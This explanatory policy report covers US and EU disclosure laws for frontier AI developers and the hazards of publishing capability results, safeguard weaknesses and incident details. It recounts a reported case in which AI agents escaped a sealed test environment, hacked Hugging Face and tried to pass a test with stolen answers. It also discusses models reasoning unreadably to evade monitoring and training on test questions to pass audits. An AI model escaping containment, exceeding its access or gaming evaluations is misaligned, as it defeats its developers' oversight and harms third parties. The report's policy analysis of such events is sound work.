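# Information hazards and race effects of mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers

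## What the law makes AI developers disclose, and to whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2025, a few laws have required these companies to report what their models can do, how they guard the models against misuse, and what has gone wrong. California passed the first such law in the United States, New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union has a parallel system under its AI Act. Legislators want governments and the public to know about risks that, for now, are visible mostly to the companies. Both critics and supporters worry that published reports might help people misuse the models. They also worry that rival companies or states might learn from the reports how far ahead a competitor is, and then hurry and take less care.

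On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, lists what outsiders still wanted to know: how strong the sealed environment was, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. Security teams at other AI companies could use the answers to check their own test environments, but an attacker might use them to get a model out of one. Competitors would also learn something about an unreleased model that they could hardly learn any other way. These different uses raise the question of who should receive which details.

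The danger from the attacker in this example is an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm from spreading true information. The danger from the competitor is a race effect, which is a change in how fast or how carefully rivals develop AI, caused by what they learn about each other. Race effects can run in either direction. A company may add a safeguard after reading about a rival's accident, or cut its testing short after reading that a rival is ahead.

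The size of either danger depends on what kind of information a report contains. A capability result is a finding about what a model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking or biological weapons. In OpenAI's case, the finding was that the agents found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A safeguard weakness is a known way in which the measures against misuse or escape fail, such as the gap in the sealed environment in this case. Incident detail describes how the event unfolded, from the first unauthorised connection until the company regained control. A single report usually contains all three. The laws sort information by what triggers the report and who receives it, not by these three kinds.

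### What the three state laws have in common

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the template. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

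Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting to its lack of specificity, and then signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a set that looks deliberately coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations.

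Under all three, a large developer must publish two kinds of document on its website. One is a safety framework, which explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it secures unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and how it responds to incidents. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these matters. The amended New York bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which gives a regulator somewhat more to enforce. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

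The other public document is a transparency report, due before or at the release of each new or substantially modified model. Much of it is routine information, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Capability results reach the public through this report, but the statutes require only summaries of them. No provision requires developers to list the known weaknesses of their safeguards, though they could hardly describe their mitigations without mentioning some.

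"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if it is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion amounts to a test of marginal uplift, the help an attacker gets from a disclosure beyond what the attacker already had. Legislators applied the test to what models output but not to what developers publish about their models.

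### What only the authorities receive

Developers must submit two kinds of report to a state authority rather than to the public. They must report each "critical safety incident", and large developers must also submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, requires developers to send them to the state's emergency management agency and to send incident reports to the Attorney General as well.

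| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; transparency report at each release | Safety framework; transparency report at each release | Both of these, plus a summary of a yearly outside audit and the redacted audit report |
| For the authority only | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Incident reports; internal-use summaries |
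| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with other law | Same | Same |
| Record of a redaction | Public note of its character and justification; unredacted text kept five years | Same | Same; full audit report kept while the model is deployed, plus five years |
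| Public-records requests | Confidential filings exempt | Confidential filings exempt | Confidential filings exempt, as are unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers held by the state |
| First yearly report on incidents, anonymised | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and direct the developer to report it to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

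The exemptions from public-records law are broad. Journalists have no right to California's incident reports under the Public Records Act, however old or harmless the reports are. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use assessments filed "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The matching cross-reference in California's law is correct, so New York's drafters probably copied the structure and moved the duty without updating the reference. A court would most likely read the exemption as the legislature meant it, but a requester could argue that it doesn't cover these assessments.

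The states also differ on which confidential filings officials may share with other parts of government. California and Illinois let officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but require them to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security first. In both states, that permission does not cover the internal-use summaries. New York's law does cover them, and it leaves the weighing of those risks to the office's discretion. Arnold and Llerena find the narrower approach puzzling, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security, and the states are poorly placed to act on it alone.

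### Who decides what to black out

The three statutes word their redaction rules almost identically. A developer may remove passages where "necessary" on one of the grounds in the table. It must describe the character and justification of the redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer may therefore shorten an explanation that would reveal what was removed.

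The public safety and cybersecurity grounds for withholding information cover concerns about attackers, but the available grounds fit concerns about racing less well. A company may withhold a training method as a trade secret, and a result that would help a foreign military may fall under national security. No ground covers a finding whose only danger is that rivals might read it and speed up. To withhold such a finding, a developer would have to present it as a trade secret, which may also be accurate.

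The developer itself decides what to redact. The statutes require it to keep the unredacted text for five years, but not to get prior approval or send that text to the state. An official who doubts a redaction therefore needs another legal route to the original. The retention requirement at least ensures that the original exists when a dispute arises, and each statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

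In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's act entitles the auditor to see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, take no copies and keep the contents confidential. The auditor then writes a report, which the company publishes with "appropriate redactions". State officials also get the redacted version, and if they ask for access to the report, they receive it "with redactions". Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected the state to hold some. As written, the act gives a private auditor a clearer right to see unredacted material than it gives the agency that is supposed to enforce the law.

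### The European arrangement

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. Companies can show compliance with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Signatories must give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, both unredacted, except that they may remove from a model report anything national security law forbids them to share. They need to publish summaries of these documents only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

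So the European regulator should have the complete document and the public a summary, whereas the American states and the public read the same redacted text. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, while the states rely on exemptions from public records law. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn from the Commission what a Californian company has not had to tell its state government.

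### Released models and models that stay inside the company

The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to an outside laboratory for evaluation does not count as deployment, and neither does the company's own use. A developer can therefore run a model internally for months, for its own research and with fewer safeguards than customers would get, before it has to publish a report on that model.

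For that period the laws rely on the quarterly summaries, but the requirements for them are weaker than they appear. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and sets no minimum content for the assessment. The company's safety framework must explain how it assesses such risks, and the company must comply with that framework. A developer that promised a thorough assessment and did none would therefore be in breach, but one that promised little could do little and still comply. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements gives companies an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously. A California developer may also replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, while in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to the change.

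The gap matters because internal models will often be the most capable ones in existence. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and for the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The public can officially learn of an event like this only through the incident-reporting rule.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Each state defines a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any one of four things:

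- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

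Under these thresholds, if a foreign intelligence service stole the complete weights of a frontier model, the clause on weights would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but all three laws share the same definition, so the answer also applies to New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach was arguably not reportable. Nobody died or was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause on deception could apply. In their reading, the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions. But one can also say that they simply used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts at the time did not reveal whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The clause also requires that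 the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and this condition was arguably met. The agents were in an evaluation, but it tested hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is, in their view, the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in capability. A breach with little monetary damage is also far less severe than an event that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion.

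That last step is open to challenge. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The July breach looks like both on OpenAI's own account. It fell short of the scale in the definition, but the deception clause requires only conduct that demonstrates an increased risk of harm on that scale, not the harm itself. Reasonable lawyers could differ on whether a small autonomous break-in is evidence of a higher chance of an enormous one. The developer makes the first judgment, because it decides whether to file.

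California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake and would have preferred his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In August, OpenAI also said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

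If the breach had been found reportable, the developer would have had to disclose very little. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and, under the reporting mechanism each state must set up, whether the incident involved internal use. Most of what outside experts wanted to know in July was detail about the incident or about a safeguard weakness, and the statutory minimum covers neither in any depth. Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the law makes reporting depend on conclusions a company often cannot reach until somebody has investigated, namely whether a model deceived it or whether the event signals greater danger. New York could improve on this, because its office may write rules that add reporting or publication duties, including for information gathered after an incident.

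### Developments in late 2026

New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust will run the scheme. A new research centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks.

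In California, Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that directs state agencies to recommend, among other things, expanded incident reporting. The deadline was 16 November, according to a forum post by Moses (2026), *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that early decisions about how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials triage incident information, will shape the state's management of these risks for years. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims, but the redaction rule makes verification harder than that description implies.

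CNA reported in September that no broad US federal rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws apply in limited cases. Publicly traded companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits and incident reports, but none had become law by late November, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

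A federal statute could still change who reads the state filings. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states allow developers to meet certain duties by complying with a qualifying federal standard. Under SB 53, California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule even if that rule doesn't require developers to send California anything. New York, however, requires developers to send it copies of the federal reports when they file them.

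So far, California is the only state with a law in force that requires AI developers to report incidents. The public cannot request these reports. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and aggregates the incidents and omits anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

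## The case for full publication and the case for withholding

The broadest proposals for openness would have AI developers publish nearly all their research. Even writers who worry about information hazards want developers to report dangerous findings to somebody. Several people have contributed to both cases, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued publicly for more transparency and co-wrote the 2023 paper that lists the dangers of reporting test results. The disagreement is mostly about which information is dangerous and who should receive it.

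### Publication as a source of evidence

Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) makes the fullest argument for requiring developers to disclose more to the public. It starts from what an international panel of scientists had called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on little evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared for a sudden jump in what models can do. The report therefore recommends rules designed to produce evidence: duties to publish information, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents. Lawmakers can then base later rules on what they learn.

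They most want evidence about marginal risk, meaning whether AI models add to the dangers society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Anthropic, which would have to comply, makes a similar case for disclosure. It argues that because people disagree about whether and when models could cause a catastrophe, published safety frameworks and system cards (the reports that accompany new models) could help policymakers decide whether they need to regulate further.

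In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on documents that companies had published about their own models to argue that the danger had recently grown. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. This example supports the value of publication more than it supports a legal duty to publish, because the companies published voluntarily.

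The argument for a duty to disclose rests on how much companies had left out. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures taken against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models in use.

They also argue that disclosures should reach the public as well as officials, because citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, and governments have few people to look for it. Publication may also change what companies do. When developers disclose their safety measures and somebody verifies them, a company that does less than its competitors attracts scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues expect the result to be a "race to the top", in which careful companies gain.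 They infer this beneficial race effect from companies' incentives and do not claim to have observed it among AI developers.

Some advocates of publication would still limit what developers publish. Developers would publish general details about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown, but would disclose specific vulnerabilities more carefully and give advance notice to the people who can fix them. Commercial secrets could go to the government alone, provided it can keep them secure. Incident reports could also be confidential, although agencies might pass anonymised findings to other developers.

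Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless think that developers could disclose much more before these limits matter. In their view, the industry has not reached the "Pareto frontier", the point where more transparency would require giving up something else, such as security. If they are right, a legislature could require companies to publish much more than they do now without helping attackers. The claim is plausible for subjects on which developers disclose almost nothing. It is harder to apply to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, because the details an outsider needs to judge such a test may also be useful to an attacker.

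### What only the developers know

The second argument for publication, made in Kolt's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, is that managing the risks of frontier systems requires current and reliable information about them, and that developers have much of it. If developers reported safety-relevant information to government, industry and civil society, policymakers could design better-targeted rules and other developers could manage their own risks better.

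Bommasani and colleagues support this argument with examples from the tobacco and energy industries. In 1954, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while research they funded privately reinforced the link to disease. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Lawsuits later revealed much of what the companies knew, and a 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

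Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute tobacco companies' motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. Their argument is in one respect stronger for AI than for tobacco, because independent scientists could link smoking to cancer by studying smokers, without the manufacturers' help, while outside scientists cannot study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Tobacco companies also managed to cast doubt on findings that were already public, which is a reason not to rely on publication alone. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want independent experts to verify what developers disclose.

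Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two examples of what developers did when no law required disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety test results, and in the meantime outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. California's law now requires a report at or before release, which should prevent this from happening again. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", and that outsiders need enough information to judge whether the companies are telling the truth.

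Wildeford would go further than the state laws do. He wants developers to disclose a dangerous capability soon after they notice it, rather than when they release the model, so that others have longer to prepare. Transformer gives the example of a company that finds its model can explain new routes to biological weapons. Biosecurity experts and officials would need to know immediately so that they could strengthen defences. An attacker would also want to read such a finding, and the example covers disclosure only to experts and officials, not to the public.

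Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, jointly argued for openness in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), weeks after the veto of SB 1047. They have argued that a country cannot deliberate about regulation if the public, and even many experts, do not know what companies are building, so they see disclosure as necessary for sensible AI regulation of any kind.

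### Openness that removes the reward for secret progress

Competitors will read whatever developers publish. Supporters of two proposals from 2026 see this as an advantage, because they argue that a company has less reason to hurry towards a discovery it cannot keep to itself.

The more modest proposal is called internal model transparency. Once a developer started using a model internally, it would have to offer researchers at competing laboratories access to it. The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement because AI systems help build their own successors. A company whose internal model is best at writing code can use it to speed up all its other research. Its competitors must then build an equally good one or fall behind in every field. Companies seem to guard this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access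 to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of GPT-5's launch.

Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has better data on scientific research. Today, Anthropic could use its coding model to overtake DeepMind in science. Under the proposal, DeepMind could also use that model, combine it with data that Anthropic lacks, and build the better science model. Anthropic would have paid for the coding model, but its competitor would have gained more from it. According to the proposal, all the companies would respond by spending less on such models and more on things they need not share, such as data. Progress at the frontier would then slow without any rule that limits its speed. Competitors' safety teams could also examine models that the public never sees. They might have noticed problems that OpenAI missed in the unreleased model involved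 in the Hugging Face breach.

The author concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because it would let companies that have fallen behind compete again. A slowdown would also be harder to negotiate among many leading companies than among a few. Companies would still have an incentive to build coding models, which earn a great deal from customers. A regulator would have to prevent developers from offering competitors a weakened version of a model, or from charging so much that nobody used it. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could continue to automate their research without sharing anything.

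The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, proposes a much more sweeping policy, which it calls "total research transparency". The public could see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs at every frontier project, almost immediately. Developers would keep secret only the model weights, a large part of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information. Research would take place in data centres that both the American and Chinese governments monitor. A cap of about one megabyte per second on data leaving these centres would make it hard to smuggle out the weights, which are very large files. Anyone could buy computing time inside and run experiments on the newest models.

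The group argues that better algorithms are a company's main protection against its competitors, and that if every company published its algorithms, none would gain much by racing to find new ones. As an example, it points out that current models write out their reasoning in readable text, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. A company might gain an edge with a model that reasons in a form people cannot read, and each company has to worry that another will try this first. If they could all see that nobody was trying it, they could all refrain. A company that did it anyway would make its model harder to monitor and would have to share the benefit with its competitors at once.

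The group guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under the plan, compared with 47% if auditors published partly redacted reports and 14% if researchers could not leave secure sites. It calls these figures very rough. It accepts the leak because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. When research is public, independent experts can look for mistakes in a developer's safety arguments, and governments need not rely on company employees who have a conflict of interest. The group admits that companies might avoid some safety research if they could not hide embarrassing results.

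This plan assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to limit how fast companies may advance, and publication would reinforce that limit. Without an agreement, publication would give every competitor the leader's methods, with no limit on their use.

The two proposals are also hard to use as arguments for the disclosures that current laws require. Both would give competitors the source of a company's advantage, whether a model or an algorithm, whereas a transparency report under California's law gives them a summary of how dangerous a new model may be. A competitor may learn from such a report that it is behind, but the report would not help it catch up.

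### Four ways in which a true report can do harm

The case for withholding begins with *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which distinguishes several forms in which dangerous information can spread. Four apply to developers' reports, and the Hugging Face breach can illustrate each.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, to use Bostrom's examples. In an incident report, the equivalent would be the working code that OpenAI's agents used to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Anyone with the code could use it against systems whose owners had not yet fixed the flaw.

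An idea hazard does not need such detail. Bostrom points out that the general idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and that showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Even if OpenAI removed the code from its report, one sentence naming the kind of weakness that let its agents out of the test environment might be enough for a skilled attacker to work out the rest.

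An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to search many possible ways of doing harm for the most promising ones, and a defender who discusses its worst vulnerabilities shortens that search. If OpenAI announced that it was adding checks to one type of software after the breach, attackers might examine that type first at other companies. The safety frameworks that state laws require carry a similar risk, because they show which dangers a developer takes most seriously. A test of marginal uplift based only on whether the information was available elsewhere would miss this hazard.

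A signalling hazard is the danger from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is the serious scholar who avoids a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like one. When OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had taken part in the breach, competitors learned that the model existed and something about its hacking ability. A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them all may also seem more reckless than one that hardly looks.

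Bostrom also classified hazards by their effects. An "enemy hazard" arises when information makes an opponent more dangerous, which is the concern about attackers. A "competitiveness hazard" is the risk that a competitor gains and one's own position weakens. A race effect is a different problem because a competitor that takes less care may harm people unconnected to either company.

Secrecy can also backfire, in Bostrom's view, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. The notes that American developers must publish about their redactions create a small version of this problem. Bostrom does not try to establish how common or serious any of these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits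 of information, so an editor can use his typology to spot a dangerous passage but not to decide whether to publish it.

### The hazards of reporting test results

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) discussed these dangers in AI testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 authors included Kokotajlo, Kolt and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results. They argued that such reports would warn other developers away from risky training methods, expose risk assessments to criticism before a model's release and prompt more research. They also listed what could go wrong.

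The paper's first concern is that testing and reporting could spread the capabilities that the tests are meant to detect. A published result might show that a new offensive technology works, and lead governments to invest in weapons programmes, cyberattacks or digital repression. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. The paper compares it to a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

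Other materials are dangerous because someone can reuse them. Questions and answers that measure a model's knowledge of weapons can also be used to train a model to have that knowledge. The prompts and training methods that testers use to bring out a hidden ability may also work on similar models. Shevlane and colleagues advise the most caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. They also worry about models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous, and compare the most original work of this kind to experiments that give a virus new abilities.

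The summaries that state laws require need not contain any of these materials, so the danger that applies most directly to the summaries is that they could encourage a weapons programme. Developers may still want to release some of the materials, because readers learn little from a result if they do not know how the developer obtained it.

The second concern is competition. If a developer shares its results before release, competitors may learn about a forthcoming product, rush to release their own and spend less time on safety. A model that scores highly on dangerous tasks is also likely to be highly capable in general, so competitors can infer from the score that they are falling behind and may sacrifice safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues cite a formal model of races to support this argument, but no case in which a company behaved this way.

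Publishing a test's questions can also make its results unreliable. The questions may end up in the data on which developers train later models, or a developer could deliberately train a model on them to pass an audit. In either case the model might pass without being any safer, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. One proposal is for developers and auditors to keep some tests private.

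To limit the competitive pressure, they sketch a policy for what developers should tell one another. A developer would promptly report important alignment problems, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, but would describe its training method only in outline unless that method was causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, it would report only that a model had passed a threshold, and would wait until deployment to share more. The threshold could be high, so that the report gave away little detail.

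This policy fits the timing of public reports under the state laws. It conflicts with Wildeford's wish for disclosure soon after a developer notices a capability, because an early warning to defenders would also reach competitors. A high threshold only partly solves the problem. Competitors learn little until a model passes the threshold, but then they all learn that the developer has made a large advance.

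### The facts in dispute

Neither side wants developers to publish working attack code before anyone can repair the flaw it exploits, and both want governments to hear about dangerous capabilities. They disagree about how much attackers gain from more general information. Bommasani and colleagues believe that developers can safely publish general details about risks, while Shevlane and colleagues fear that even a result published without further detail could prompt someone to start a weapons programme. Which view is right depends largely on what attackers already know and whether a lack of knowledge is what holds them back.

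The two sides make opposite predictions about how competitors will respond to the same report. A company that reads about a competitor's new model and its safeguards might improve its own safeguards to avoid looking careless, or it might shorten its testing to catch up. It could also do both, at different times or in different parts of the business.

Reporting to the government alone would avoid much of the danger from attackers and competitors, but only if officials can keep the reports secure and have enough skilled staff to act on them. Bommasani and colleagues make security a condition of sharing commercial secrets with the government. They prefer public disclosure partly because governments have limited resources.

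The remaining dispute is over how much independent experts can check once a developer has removed the sensitive parts of a report. Withholding does little harm if they can still find most of the errors, but if they need the missing details to do so, the public has only the developer's assurance that its model is safe.

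## Proposals to tell regulators more than the public

A developer that does not publish a dangerous finding can still send it to a government agency, a testing organisation or even a competitor. Giving different audiences different amounts of detail is called tiered disclosure. Like advocates of publication, its supporters want somebody outside the company to know about a danger, but they doubt that everybody needs to know.

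### Why a small audience may be enough

Suppose a developer finds that its model can alter a toxin's genetic sequence so that companies selling synthetic DNA no longer recognise an order for it as dangerous. Only those companies can change their screening software, and only a few agencies can press them to do so. Telling these companies and agencies would provide most of the protection that disclosure can offer. Publishing the method would also reach many people who can do nothing useful with it, and perhaps a few who would use it in an attack.

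O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, built a proposal on this reasoning after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities. They borrowed from software security, where people who find a flaw often tell the maker privately and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. In their account, defenders can prevent harm from a new capability only if attackers do not know about it or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Tiered disclosure is meant to keep attackers unaware of the capability for longer.

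However, secrecy about a model's capabilities is weakest when the developer has released the model's weights, which is when defenders need it most. Anybody can then run the model and discover what it does, so the secret may not last long. If the developer instead restricts access to the model, most attackers cannot use it even if they know what it can do. Secrecy then mainly protects against states and companies that could build a similar model once they knew it was possible.

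The comparison with software is also limited. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once the maker has repaired it and users have installed the update, but nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues expect later developers to reproduce today's most advanced capabilities at much lower cost, so a delay gives defenders time to prepare but does not remove the danger.

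### What governments would get, and what competitors might see

Kolt and his co-authors propose that the subject of the information should determine who receives it. Only government would receive details of how a company builds and uses its models, including a model's architecture, training data and computing power, and the company's plans for future training runs. Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses and safeguards would go to government, to other developers, and to independent experts in universities and civil society. A developer would receive such information only if it contributed its own.

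Some recipients would get less information than others in the same tier. A developer might tell only some agencies about a dangerous capability. Competitors and outside experts might get an anonymised incident report, while officials with good security would get one that names the company. The competitors' version would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data.

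These categories protect trade secrets better than they protect against attackers. In Kolt's cybersecurity examples, only government receives the list of known flaws in the software a developer relies on. Government, competitors and outside experts all receive the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. Evidence that a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen goes to the same groups. Kolt and his co-authors expect the outside experts to keep such material secure, but it would still reach far more people than the training data would. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap. A new method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and an improvement that a competitor would like to copy, and they do not say exactly where to draw the line.

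O'Brien and colleagues would instead have developers, contracted testers and independent researchers report dangerous capabilities to a single "coordinator", preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", meaning whoever can reduce that particular danger. In their example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and CISA verifies the finding. Officials might then use the model to find flaws and have the infrastructure's owners repair them.

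The scheme counts other AI companies as defenders because they may need to check whether their own models have the same capability and may have the expertise to help with countermeasures. Sharing information through the coordinator is meant as a minimum, so companies could still share it directly with one another or with particular agencies.

Many of the people O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague to support such a system. Companies might swamp the coordinator by reporting everything for fear of liability, or report nothing because they were unsure that the law would protect them. The proposal was also made while an executive order by President Biden required developers to send test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a federal coordinator would now depend on voluntary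 reports and whatever the states chose to forward.

### What evaluators would see

An outside evaluator often needs details that would be of little use to an official. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information for evaluators: minimal, substantial and comprehensive. It applies these levels to training data, how a company has set up the model for use, the company's own test results, and its safeguards.

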